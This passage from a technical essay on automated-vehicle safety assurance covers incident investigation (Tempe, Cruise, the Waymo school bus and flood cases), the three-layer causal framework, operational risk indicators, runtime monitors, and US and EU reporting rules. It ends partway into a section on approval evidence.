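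Nobody can explain the second shuttle's failures, so its developer retrains the neural network without knowing whether this will fix them. To show with the same confidence that the new version fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the developer needs another 30,000 hours without a failure. The first developer's shortcut works only if the explanation is correct. If reflections did not contribute to the failures, the 300 approaches tested the wrong condition.

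### Reconstruction, explanation and prediction

Investigators can reconstruct an incident but fail to explain it or predict whether it will recur. Reconstructing it means putting its events in order. Explaining it means finding something that, had it been different, would have changed the outcome. Predicting whether it will recur means applying that explanation to situations that have not happened yet.

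Recorded data let the NTSB reconstruct what the Uber car's software did in the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash. According to the summary in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), part of the explanation is that the software reset its prediction of the pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so a system that kept her earlier positions could probably have worked out that she was heading into the car's lane.

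This explanation suggests that the same reset could also delay the response to anyone who is hard for the software to classify, such as a person pushing a wheelchair or carrying a mattress. Engineers could check this by running recordings of such people through the software. They could not calculate how often the delay would happen on the road without knowing how often the cars meet such people.

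Investigators can also stop looking for causes too early. Uber had suppressed emergency braking in its own software to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to prevent conflicts with the system under test. These decisions left the operator as the last protection. An investigator who stopped at the tracking reset would recommend better tracking software, but the system would still depend on an attentive operator.

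### Causes at three layers

Burton, McDermid and their colleagues developed a framework that makes investigators look beyond the vehicle. They first set it out in Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems*, a report for an initiative that the Royal Academy of Engineering coordinates. The names of its three layers vary a little between publications, but their content is stable:

- The technical and human layer covers the design and safety analysis of the system, and the tasks that people perform with it. It includes bystanders who never agreed to take part.
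- The management layer covers how organisations coordinate design, operation and maintenance, including across their suppliers.
- The regulatory layer covers laws, standards and other incentives, through which governments express how much risk society accepts.

Within each layer, the analyst looks for causes of complexity, its consequences, and the systemic failures that follow. Burton and McDermid define a systemic failure as one that arises from interactions between components, or between the system and its environment. The analyst also notes which controls could have interrupted the sequence, at design time or in operation, and which factors made it worse.

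Burton (2021), in *Automated driving and safety*, gives an example for each of two layers. At the regulatory layer, multiple jurisdictions and politicised decisions can create conflicting objectives that lead an authority to allow an unsafe system onto the road with nobody properly accountable for it. At the technical and human layer, supervising an automated car is so monotonous that the operator may stop paying attention and fail to react.

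Burton and colleagues apply the framework to the Tempe accident and identify causes at all three layers. Arizona had to balance business interests against its duty to regulate, poorly understood the risks of a fast-changing technology, and lost control of the testing. Uber was under market pressure, had inadequate engineering and release processes, and passed responsibility to an operator it had not trained or supervised well enough. At the technical and human layer, Uber underestimated how complex the street was and gave too little thought to how the software, the operator, pedestrians and the road layout would affect one another. Burton and colleagues conclude that the software's insufficiencies and the operator's behaviour resulted at least partly from problems in the two layers above.

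This is a convincing account of the crash but a weak test of the framework. Burton and colleagues used the framework to arrange and connect findings from a report in which the NTSB had already blamed the operator, Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Its categories, such as "competing objectives" and "rapid technological change", are also broad enough to fit almost any accident involving new technology. Burton and colleagues do not report whether two teams working separately would fill in the framework in the same way. They acknowledge that the framework shows only the highest-level dependencies and that validation in other domains is still under way.

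This paper's accepted manuscript analyses only one accident, in Tempe, although Burton and McDermid later cited the paper as an analysis of fatal accidents in both development and series production. For series production, the manuscript discusses what could go wrong with automated lane keeping systems, which were then about to reach British motorways.

On some of these motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. Burton and colleagues found that the regulations for lane keeping systems did not mention these signs or require cars to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulations and still drive on under the X, and it would be unclear who was liable. Human drivers who saw this might follow the car. Burton and colleagues suggest changing the specification, or having the road infrastructure direct all the automated cars to move the same way. They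 add that this extra connectivity would create security weaknesses that would need separate analysis.

The lane keeping analysis is more impressive than the Tempe analysis because no accident report had supplied the answer. Closed lanes have also been a problem for a different kind of automated vehicle. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Still, an engineer who read the United Nations lane keeping regulation alongside the British motorway rules might have noticed the red X without any framework.

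### Tempe, San Francisco and the school buses

The records from Tempe showed which labels the software gave the pedestrian and when. In their summary, Burton and colleagues do not say what in the sensor data made the software change from one label to the next. The main lessons hardly depend on that explanation, since Uber could have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, allowed the car to brake and supervised its operators without knowing why the labels changed.

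In the Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver first struck the pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to conduct a technical investigation and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. The recorded data show that the car dragged her because its software had registered a side impact, but the side camera's images cannot show why the software did not recognise the trapped pedestrian in them.

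Quinn Emanuel investigated the conduct of Cruise's staff and found that they had not clearly told regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They had relied on a video to show this, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The law firm blamed poor leadership and errors of judgement, among other things. A company can therefore have an excellent recording of an accident while the authority still lacks the most important fact about it.

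The school bus incidents have at least two different causes. Waymo gave its account of the first in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that NHTSA requires manufacturers to file for a recall. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

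The older feature had caused no such behaviour before the new prediction method arrived, so this looks like a clear example of a systemic failure. In its account, Waymo does not say whether the new predictions were wrong, or were right and exposed a bad order of priorities. It also does not explain why pre-release tests missed the problem. The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

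The January 2026 incident in Austin had another cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer about whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, in daylight and clear weather, which makes the error harder to understand. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Four cars with human drivers then passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No".

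After the robotaxi drove on, the car behind it passed the bus too. This resembles the copying that Burton and colleagues feared at the red X, although the video cannot show whether the driver was copying the robotaxi or would have passed the bus anyway.

| Case | Specification | Performance | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Made no provision for jaywalkers and ruled out late emergency braking | Software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and resetting her predicted path | Uber supervised its operators poorly, and Arizona supervised Uber poorly |
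| San Francisco, 2023 | Told the car to pull over after a side impact | Software misjudged the impact and did not recognise the trapped pedestrian | Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Let "do not block priority vehicles" override "stay stopped" | New prediction method made the car treat itself as an obstruction | Release process let the conflict through, for reasons Waymo has not explained |
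| School bus, January 2026 | Let the car proceed on an assistant's answer | Car stopped correctly and asked | Assistant gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet established why |

The entries for the school buses are an interpretation of Waymo's account and the NTSB's preliminary facts. Neither organisation has classified them this way, and other analysts might classify some entries differently. For example, the missing provision for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification, but it may have gone unnoticed because Uber's risk assessment was weak. Even so, each case involved more than a poorly performing component, and an authority that had examined only the perception software would have missed much of what went wrong.

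### Where the Waymo investigations stand

Two federal agencies are still investigating the school bus incidents. NHTSA opened its first evaluation in October 2025 after a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta. The car had come out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

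The school district in Austin soon documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo installed it gradually. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave their buses, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. According to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

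On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to review whether Waymo's remedy worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the earlier evaluation, which NHTSA closed. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents after the fix, which it has not yet established. The query was still open on 20 November.

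The NTSB's separate investigation has not determined a probable cause. It has added another incident in Austin, from 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*, 2026). The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

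NHTSA states that most incidents came after the fix, but this could be true even if the fix made them much rarer. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, whereas NHTSA's evaluation continued for almost a year afterwards. If cars passed four stopped school buses a week in those eight weeks and one a week in 36 school weeks after the fix, there would be 32 incidents before and 36 after, even though the weekly rate fell by three quarters. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. In December 2025, it had already asked Waymo for the number of such encounters.

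The later incidents show that Waymo's explanation was a poor basis for predicting whether its cars would keep passing school buses. The explanation may be entirely correct for the autumn of 2025, but nobody could have used it to predict the January incident, in which the car stayed stopped until a person gave it false information.

### What recorders show about a learned component

A conventional event data recorder stores values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. In the Tempe crash, such a device could have shown how fast the car was going and when it slowed, but not that the software had misclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle.

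Investigators of automated vehicles therefore ask for much more. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of each incident, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it, synchronised with displays of the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and everyone's speed. Waymo also had to give the software version each car was running and all video of any remote assistance. NHTSA separately asked for an explanation of each decision, with further views of perception and planning wherever the video did not make the behaviour clear, so it did not expect even a detailed reconstruction to explain the car's behaviour in every case.

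Such records are most useful for explaining a decision when one part of the software passes a meaningful quantity to another. If a log contains a value for "blocking a priority vehicle", an engineer can see it change just before the car moves off. Burton and McDermid exclude end-to-end driving from their proposal. One good reason to do so is that a single learned model may produce no such value to record for incident analysis.

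A recorder can store the image that enters a learned component and the label that comes out. The component calculates the label from the image using millions of numerical weights, and an investigator usually cannot say what a given weight stands for. Storing every intermediate value would give the investigator more numbers without making them easier to interpret.

Engineers can learn more by experimenting with the recording. Suppose a shuttle fails to brake for a woman carrying a ladder. Its pedestrian detector gave her a score of 0.31, and the shuttle brakes only above 0.5. The engineers run the same image through the same software and get 0.31, which confirms the reconstruction. They then edit out the ladder, and the score rises to 0.82.

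Editing out the ladder also removed a shadow across the woman's face and left a slight blur, so any of these three changes could have altered the detector's score. The engineers therefore collect new images of 200 people with ladders and 200 similar people without. If the detector misses 60 people in the first group and 10 in the second, ladders predict failures. If it misses about 10 in each, the ladder explanation was wrong or applied only to that one image.

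Even when the analysis succeeds, the engineers know that ladders matter but not what the network learned about them. It might respond to any long object that crosses a person's outline, in which case skis and fishing rods would cause the same failure, or it might respond only to the pattern of the rungs. The engineers can test other objects to find out, but only the ones they think of.

For these experiments, investigators also need the original sensor data and the exact software version, in addition to a label and a timestamp, because a network retrained since the incident may give a different score. Some software processes images at slightly different moments on each run, so a repeat may not reproduce the original result, and the stored output is then the only evidence of what the car did.

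A recorder on the vehicle does not help investigators understand the answer given by the assistant in Michigan. For that, they would want to know what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it and how many other cars were waiting for a reply.

### Checking investigability before approval

An obvious objection to this is that an authority has to decide on approval before there is any accident to analyse, and by the time there is one, someone may be dead.

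Earlier accidents partly answer the objection, because an authority can turn their causes into questions for the next applicant. Burton and colleagues suggest that developers can use field tests to check the assumptions behind the Tempe tests, such as how attentive an operator is or how often pedestrians cross a certain type of road. But this works only for causes already found. Investigators at Tempe, for example, would not have learned to ask about a conflict between waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way.

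Before approval, an authority can check whether investigators would be able to explain a failure. For example, it could use a blind trial, though this is not an established procedure. An independent laboratory would cause 20 failures in the vehicle, on a proving ground or in simulation, and keep the causes secret. These might include a dirty lens, an outdated map, a network trained on deliberately mislabelled images, and a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The developer's investigators would receive only what the vehicle and its control centre normally record.

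The authority should score investigators separately on reconstructing each failure, finding its cause, and identifying which small changes to the situation would have prevented it. If they reconstructed 19 of the 20 failures, found the cause of 12, and did little better than guessing on the third task, that would suggest good recorders but a poor understanding of the system. The estimated success rate for finding causes would still be imprecise, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 36 and 81 per cent.

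A developer could improve its score by fitting better recorders to the test vehicle than to the vehicles it sells, so the authority would have to require identical equipment on both. A bias towards familiar causes would be harder to prevent, because the laboratory can only stage failures that someone has thought of, and these are probably easier to diagnose than unforeseen ones.

Near misses during test drives help here because nobody chose their causes. Burton and McDermid want regulators to ensure that the root causes of accidents, and preferably of near misses, are analysed. If a car like Uber's had kept reclassifying someone crossing the road, but an attentive operator had braked in time, the log would have contained the same resets as in Tempe and nobody would have been hurt. Investigators could have found the problem, though they would have had to simulate what the car would have done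 without the operator.

The drawback of a near miss is that no laboratory knows the correct explanation. The authority can still ask the investigators to write down what their explanation predicts before they test it. If they blame low sun, the failure should return when they replay the scene with low sun and disappear when they replay it with the sun higher. If a team's predictions keep failing, the team does not understand its system, even if its reports are plausible.

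The trial could also test the organisation. Engineering X lists rehearsing for emergencies among the controls that reduce risk in operation. An authority could stage a collision with a dummy trapped under the car, then measure how long the company takes to report that the car moved afterwards. This might have exposed Cruise's problem with the video without anyone being hurt.

An authority should not accept a high score for investigability in place of evidence that a first accident is unlikely. A developer might explain every staged failure perfectly and still have a car that hits people too often. Good investigators can prevent another accident of the same kind, but only after the first has harmed someone.

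## Monitoring the system in operation

Monitoring is meant to reveal a growing danger before it hurts anyone. A leading indicator, such as a rise in hard braking, may warn of such a danger, while a lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. The same observation can be either kind, depending on the harm in question. A scraped bumper is a lagging indicator of minor damage but may be a leading indicator of serious crashes. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a study for Britain's planned regulatory system, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that regulators need both kinds of indicator.

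A system that can be monitored in operation may be easier to assure. Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 hours a year, and assessors estimate a 10 per cent chance that each fleet's software has a hidden flaw that would cause one serious crash per 10,000 hours. In the first fleet, the flaw gives no warning and would cause ten crashes in a year. Given the 10 per cent chance that the flaw exists, the expected number of crashes is one. In the second fleet, the flaw would also cause a near miss every 200 hours, and the operator stops the service after five near misses. That would take 1,000 hours on average, during which the flaw would cause 0.1 crashes, so the expected number is 0.01. Approving the second fleet therefore carries a hundredth of the expected harm, even though the assessors know no more about it before launch.

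This advantage depends on a quick response. Waymo found the first known school bus case through field monitoring, according to NHTSA, but more than six weeks passed before the cars started to receive corrected software.

### The task and the safety arrangements

Burton and McDermid list the ability to monitor among the dimensions of task complexity, and it is partly a property of the task. Whether rising risk leaves measurable traces depends on the function and its setting. Brake pads wear gradually, and anyone can measure their thickness, but a child who runs out from behind a van gives no earlier sign that an instrument could record.

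The operator's sensors, staff and procedures determine whether anyone measures those traces. If an operator stops inspecting the brake pads, a shuttle becomes harder to monitor, even though the street and the shuttle's function stay the same. An assessor would therefore have to check each applicant's sensors, staff and procedures.

TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework* proposes such a check. The authority would assess a vehicle's monitoring capability at type approval, and the manufacturer would write a manual on what to monitor. The operator would then use the manual to define its own duties in a safety case for the deployment. However, if a type of failure has no precursors, neither good arrangements nor more staff will find any.

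### Four classes of indicator

Burton and McDermid divide operational risk indicators into four classes. They do not set thresholds, so the figures below are invented for a small shuttle fleet.

| Class | What the operator measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Floods in an underpass on the route, with two a year expected | Three within three months | Close the underpass to shuttles and reopen the assurance case |
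| Interaction with people | Interventions by remote staff, normally three per 1,000 km | Six per 1,000 km over a week | Lower the top speed and review the recordings |
| Technical behaviour | Share of camera images that software flags as unlike the training data, normally 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent over one minute | The shuttle slows down and stops at the next safe place |
| Validity of the assurance case | Safety claims that rest on tests of an older software version | Any claim about braking or detecting people | Go back to the older version until engineers have repeated the tests |

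Indicators of the first class test the assurance case's assumptions about the surroundings. Burton and McDermid point out that operators may have to make some of the observations through the vehicle itself. This can hide the problem they are looking for, because a shuttle that does not recognise deep water will not count floods. A water gauge in the underpass would be more reliable than the shuttle's log.

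More frequent interventions may mean that conditions have changed and risk has risen. A drop in interventions is harder to interpret, since the shuttle may have improved or bored staff may have stopped noticing its mistakes. Counting interventions would also have missed the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin. An operator could find such errors by having a second person answer a sample of the same queries.

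Technical indicators include the health of critical components and how often a supervising system has to step in. The vehicle can respond to many of these by itself within seconds. People usually have to respond to the other classes of indicator, because the vehicle has no programmed reaction to things like a new car park or an outdated test.

For the fourth class, Burton and McDermid want developers to state the limits within which each claim holds, how often someone must review the assurance case, and which events trigger an extra review. Without such limits, nobody could tell whether three floods in three months contradict an assurance case that describes flooding as "rare".

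### A flooded underpass

Continuous assurance means collecting evidence during operation and using it to re-evaluate the assurance case. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives in-service monitoring two purposes: to validate the assumptions of the safety case and to identify where remedial action is needed. The flood indicator in the table can serve both.

In this invented case, the developer estimates how often a shuttle will drive into deep water:

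entries per year = floods per year × approaches per flood × P(shuttle fails to stop)

= 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2

The figure of two floods a year comes from ten years of city records, the ten approaches from the timetable, and the 1 per cent from tests. The developer has set a limit of 0.5 entries a year, so the argument holds for up to five floods a year. If floods are independent and average two a year, the chance of three or more in a given three-month period is 1.4 per cent.

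In the seventh week of the first autumn, the water gauge records a third flood. The operator closes the underpass to its shuttles that day, and the developer reopens the assurance case. Its engineers go back to the city's records and find four floods in the first eight years and 16 in the last two. A supermarket uphill had paved a large car park at the start of those two years. The average of two floods a year was correct for the whole decade, but the recent rate was eight a year.

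With eight floods a year, the estimate rises to 0.8 entries, which exceeds the limit even though the shuttle still stops for water 99 per cent of the time, as it did in the tests.

The developer now restricts the ODD so that shuttles may use the underpass only if a nearby gauge has measured less than 10 mm of rain in the past hour. In the records, nine out of ten floods followed heavier rain than that, so the estimate falls to 0.08 entries a year. The restriction means that shuttles sometimes detour past a school, so the assurance case needs new claims about children at the kerb. The developer also has to show that the operator would notice a broken rain gauge.

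If the city later installs a pump, the developer may want to lift the restriction. By the calculation used for test driving, 0.6 years (about seven months) without a flood would show with 95 per cent confidence that floods now occur fewer than five times a year. That period would have to include the wet season.

Waymo similarly restricted its cars in April 2026, after an unoccupied robotaxi in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit but still drove into the water. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company tightened its weather-related controls and changed its maps on the day of the incident. Transport Topics reported that it also limited access to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur. The later recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in mid-May Waymo was still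 developing the full remedy (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026)).

Unlike the invented developer, Waymo had a problem with how its car reacted to water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that may slow but not stop after it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane. The restriction made this reaction matter less often while engineers worked on the software.

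Flooding caused trouble again on 18 November, when several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Restrictions on higher-speed roads may have helped little there.

### Monitors on board the vehicle

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is operating. In a self-adaptive system, the monitor can also change what the system does. Burton and McDermid divide such a system into two parts. The managed system does the main task, such as driving. The managing system observes the managed system and its surroundings, estimates the current risk, and makes a change, such as lowering the speed, when the risk becomes too high.

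In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) design a monitor for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and it parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden by an object, and use a fault tree to find the conditions that could contribute to it. They then give each condition measurable limits. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and fog is in the worst category when visibility is below 60 metres.

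A Bayesian network, a set of linked conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the training data and the neural network. As the car moves, the monitor enters the current measurements and calculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, along with the variance of that estimate. The car could then slow down if the detector is probably working badly, or if too little is known about how well it works in such conditions.

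Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits automatically, using simulated drives. Two of their example rules conflict. Under the same light, fog and sun conditions, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if rain does not exceed 1.84 cm an hour. At 60 km/h in light rain, the car would be both inside and outside its ODD. Engineers should therefore check such limits before using them in a monitor.

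A managing system can also interfere with a human supervisor. For example, a monitor might order a shuttle to slow down while a remote operator is trying to move it off a level crossing. Burton and McDermid recommend designing self-adaptation carefully where a person supervises closely, as with lane keeping, because the person may otherwise misjudge what the system is doing. Where close supervision is impossible, they would allow more self-adaptation or even require it.

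Each adaptation also has to be safe. Developers need continuing evidence that the system meets its requirements after a change, and would like to get it without revalidating the whole system. Burton and McDermid count both among the open challenges.

### Shared blind spots

Burton and McDermid raise an objection to the whole idea. If developers can define the conditions in which a shuttle should adapt, they can build the shuttle itself to cope with them, and the managing system is unnecessary. If they cannot define those conditions, they cannot program the managing system to recognise them either. A team that never thought of floods will not build a flood monitor, and a monitor trained on the same photographs of dry roads as the shuttle's detector may fail on the same wet roads.

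They reply that the managing system can use a fundamentally different model and observe things that the managed system cannot. For example, a monitor could compare the shuttle's path with those of human drivers. If every car ahead turns round before the underpass and the shuttle continues, something is probably wrong. The monitor would not need a concept of a flood, and it could work equally well for a fallen power line that nobody had thought of.

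This monitor would fail where human drivers are wrong. In Austin, it would have flagged the robotaxi's correct decision to wait for the stopped school bus, because four human-driven cars passed the bus. It would also be useless on an empty road, where there are no human drivers to compare the robotaxi with.

A different model also has blind spots, so using one in the monitor helps to the extent that they differ from the managed system's. Burton and McDermid see some value in letting the managed system optimise service while the managing system restricts it for safety, but they expect that the semantic gap will be hard to escape this way in complex systems. Someone still has to decide what the monitor should treat as dangerous, and may leave something out.

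### False alarms and sudden changes

Dangerous moments are rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms. If 100 cars each drive ten hours a day, they drive for a total of 60,000 minutes a day. Suppose one minute in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of dangerous minutes and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will raise about 60 false alarms a day and one real alarm roughly every two days. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, and staff may soon stop taking them seriously.

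If the cars brake hard at every alarm, the 60 needless stops a day may cause crashes. Suppressing the response, as Uber did in Tempe, leaves the car with less protection when the danger is real.

Burton and McDermid ask how to distinguish genuine deviations from transient effects that correct themselves. The simplest way is to act only if a warning persists, which reduces false alarms. But a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres during a three-second wait. A delay matters less for a fleet indicator that changes over weeks. However, if an operator tracks 40 independent indicators, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, at least one will give a false alarm in about a third of weeks.

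Burton and McDermid warn that complex systems can pass tipping points, after which their state changes rapidly and simple health monitoring may react too late. On a wet road, for example, a shuttle may brake almost normally as the water deepens, until its tyres suddenly lose contact with the surface. Monitoring water depth and speed can show how close the shuttle is to this tipping point, while braking distances alone may show little beforehand.

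This works only if engineers know where the tipping point is. It also cannot help with a faulty software update, which may change every car's behaviour at once. An operator can limit the damage by installing the update on five cars first and watching them for a week, though a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would probably not appear in so few cars.

### Evidence that an indicator works

An operator should rely on an indicator only if it predicts harm, and there is little public evidence about which ones do. In January 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data from the automotive industry on the kind of monitoring and feedback they propose. They took an example from healthcare, where a Bayesian analysis of patient data had identified different causes from the earlier hazard analysis. They also expect people to discover many leading indicators only by looking back at what a system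 did, in time for its next version.

Traffic data give some support for using near misses to estimate collisions, since the estimates that Åsljung and colleagues derived from near misses agreed with accident statistics. However, an operator would want to know whether a rise in near misses after a software update will be followed by a rise in crashes, and agreement with an overall crash rate does not establish that it will.

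A company could test directly whether an indicator such as hard braking predicts crashes. It might rank its routes by their rate of hard braking in spring, split them into two halves with equal mileage, and compare the number of crashes in the following months. If the half with more hard braking really has twice the crash rate, the company needs about 70 crashes in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At one crash per million kilometres on the calmer routes, that takes about 47 million kilometres of driving across both halves. The Los Angeles Times gives a figure of 170 million fully autonomous miles (about 274 million kilometres) for Waymo alone, more than five times that distance.

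Even a clear difference could mislead, because busy streets may cause both hard braking and crashes. The company would also have to check whether crashes increase on the same streets after hard braking increases, which would require much more data.

Companies can also influence the indicators they report to a regulator, which makes those indicators less reliable. Burton and McDermid suggest reporting fleet-wide numbers of interventions by human operators, technical updates and changes to the assurance case. A company could lower the number of interventions by telling its staff to intervene less. Many updates may mean that the system has problems or that the company is diligent about maintaining it, so a regulator that treated them as a warning might discourage repairs.

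### Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

Burton and McDermid note that EU Regulation 2022/1426 makes in-service reporting a prerequisite for type approval of fully automated vehicles. WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, adopted an international regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report it, so that authorities can assess the vehicles after deployment (UN News, 2026).

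These reports will matter a great deal because the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained to WP.29 in March (GlobalAutoRegs). How well authorities can detect rising risk will depend on whether they receive data on near misses and distances travelled as well as crashes.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the companies served with it to report crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle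 had to be towed away.

Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. A company that fails to report may have to pay up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring crash reports on these systems when the only serious consequence is that a vehicle is towed away.

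*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the expected number of crash reports to NHTSA at 9,574 a year. About 5,425 would be first reports of crashes with automated driving systems and 3,704 with driver assistance, and the rest would be updates. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, but companies may ask it to keep confidential whether a vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). When NHTSA agrees, outsiders cannot check whether the vehicle was operating within its ODD, which is one of the most important assumptions in the assurance case.

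The order does not collect total mileage, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. If a company's reports double from 50 to 100 while its fleet drives three times as far, its crash rate has fallen by a third. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies. Outside researchers therefore cannot use the data to test whether near misses predict crashes.

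NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and a series of minor crashes may expose a defect before someone dies. But the order requires a report only when there is a physical impact, so it could not have revealed Waymo's first school bus violations, which caused no collisions. Once NHTSA investigates, it can demand further data, including mileage.

The missing mileage data also make it harder to tell whether crashes point to a fault in one manufacturer's vehicles or in the specification. Under the British framework that Burton and McDermid discuss, a regulator would compare accident rates with a target. If only one manufacturer exceeded it, the regulator would work with that company to improve its vehicles and its evidence, but if all of them did, the regulator might conclude that the specification was at fault and change the technical rules. NHTSA says its programme does not currently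 support like-for-like comparisons between technologies.

The order, issued in April 2025, is due to expire after three years, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. A separate rulemaking on automated driving performance would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to the Office of Management and Budget. In June 2026, however, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

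## How the assessment can inform approval

Monitoring data arrive only after a vehicle is on the road. An assessment of task complexity can influence approval only if it is done earlier, while the developer can still change the design and the authority can still reject it.

Burton and McDermid outline a procedure in which the manufacturer first analyses the task and the uncertainty it expects. It uses the result to refine its hazard analysis to cover more possible causes of failure, then chooses safety measures for design and operation. As part of approval, regulators could require an evaluation of how task complexity affects the system's safety. Burton and McDermid suggest that this evaluation use a fixed set of criteria and include an analysis of which existing standards apply. They also propose standard definitions of common use cases, so that an authority could, for example, judge city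 shuttles from two manufacturers against the same description.

They do not specify who should check a manufacturer's evaluation. It would be safest to use reviewers who can see the raw data and whom the manufacturer neither employs nor chooses.

### Evidence for each dimension

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in a city. At some junctions without traffic lights, the shuttles have to turn left across the oncoming lane and then drive over a pedestrian crossing on the side street. Burton and McDermid do not list the evidence a manufacturer should submit, so the evidence and findings below are illustrations.

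| Dimension | Evidence from the manufacturer | Possible finding for the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the specification | Rules of behaviour that outsiders have tried to break, a risk criterion and the body that chose it, and estimates of how often unrecorded scenario types occur | No rule covers a pedestrian who waves the shuttle through and then starts walking |
| Inherent technical uncertainty | Failure rates for each situation, with the number of observations | The test data contain only 30 motorcycles approaching at dusk |
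| Ability to understand behaviour | Results of a trial in which investigators diagnose failures without knowing the causes | Nobody can explain why the shuttle sometimes hesitates halfway through a turn |
| Adequacy of assessment methods | Simulated and real results for the same scenes, and a list of situations that no test covers | Simulated pedestrians never change their minds |
| Ability to monitor | The precursors that the operator counts, and the time it needs to suspend the service | The operator counts hard braking during turns and can suspend all left turns within an hour |

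For each finding, reviewers should ask whether more work would resolve it. Even if the shuttle detected all 30 motorcycles, its true miss rate at dusk could be almost 10 per cent, but a few months of recording would reduce that uncertainty. The waving pedestrian is a harder problem because the developer can write a rule for this gesture but cannot know how many other gestures still lack one.

### From a finding to a safety measure

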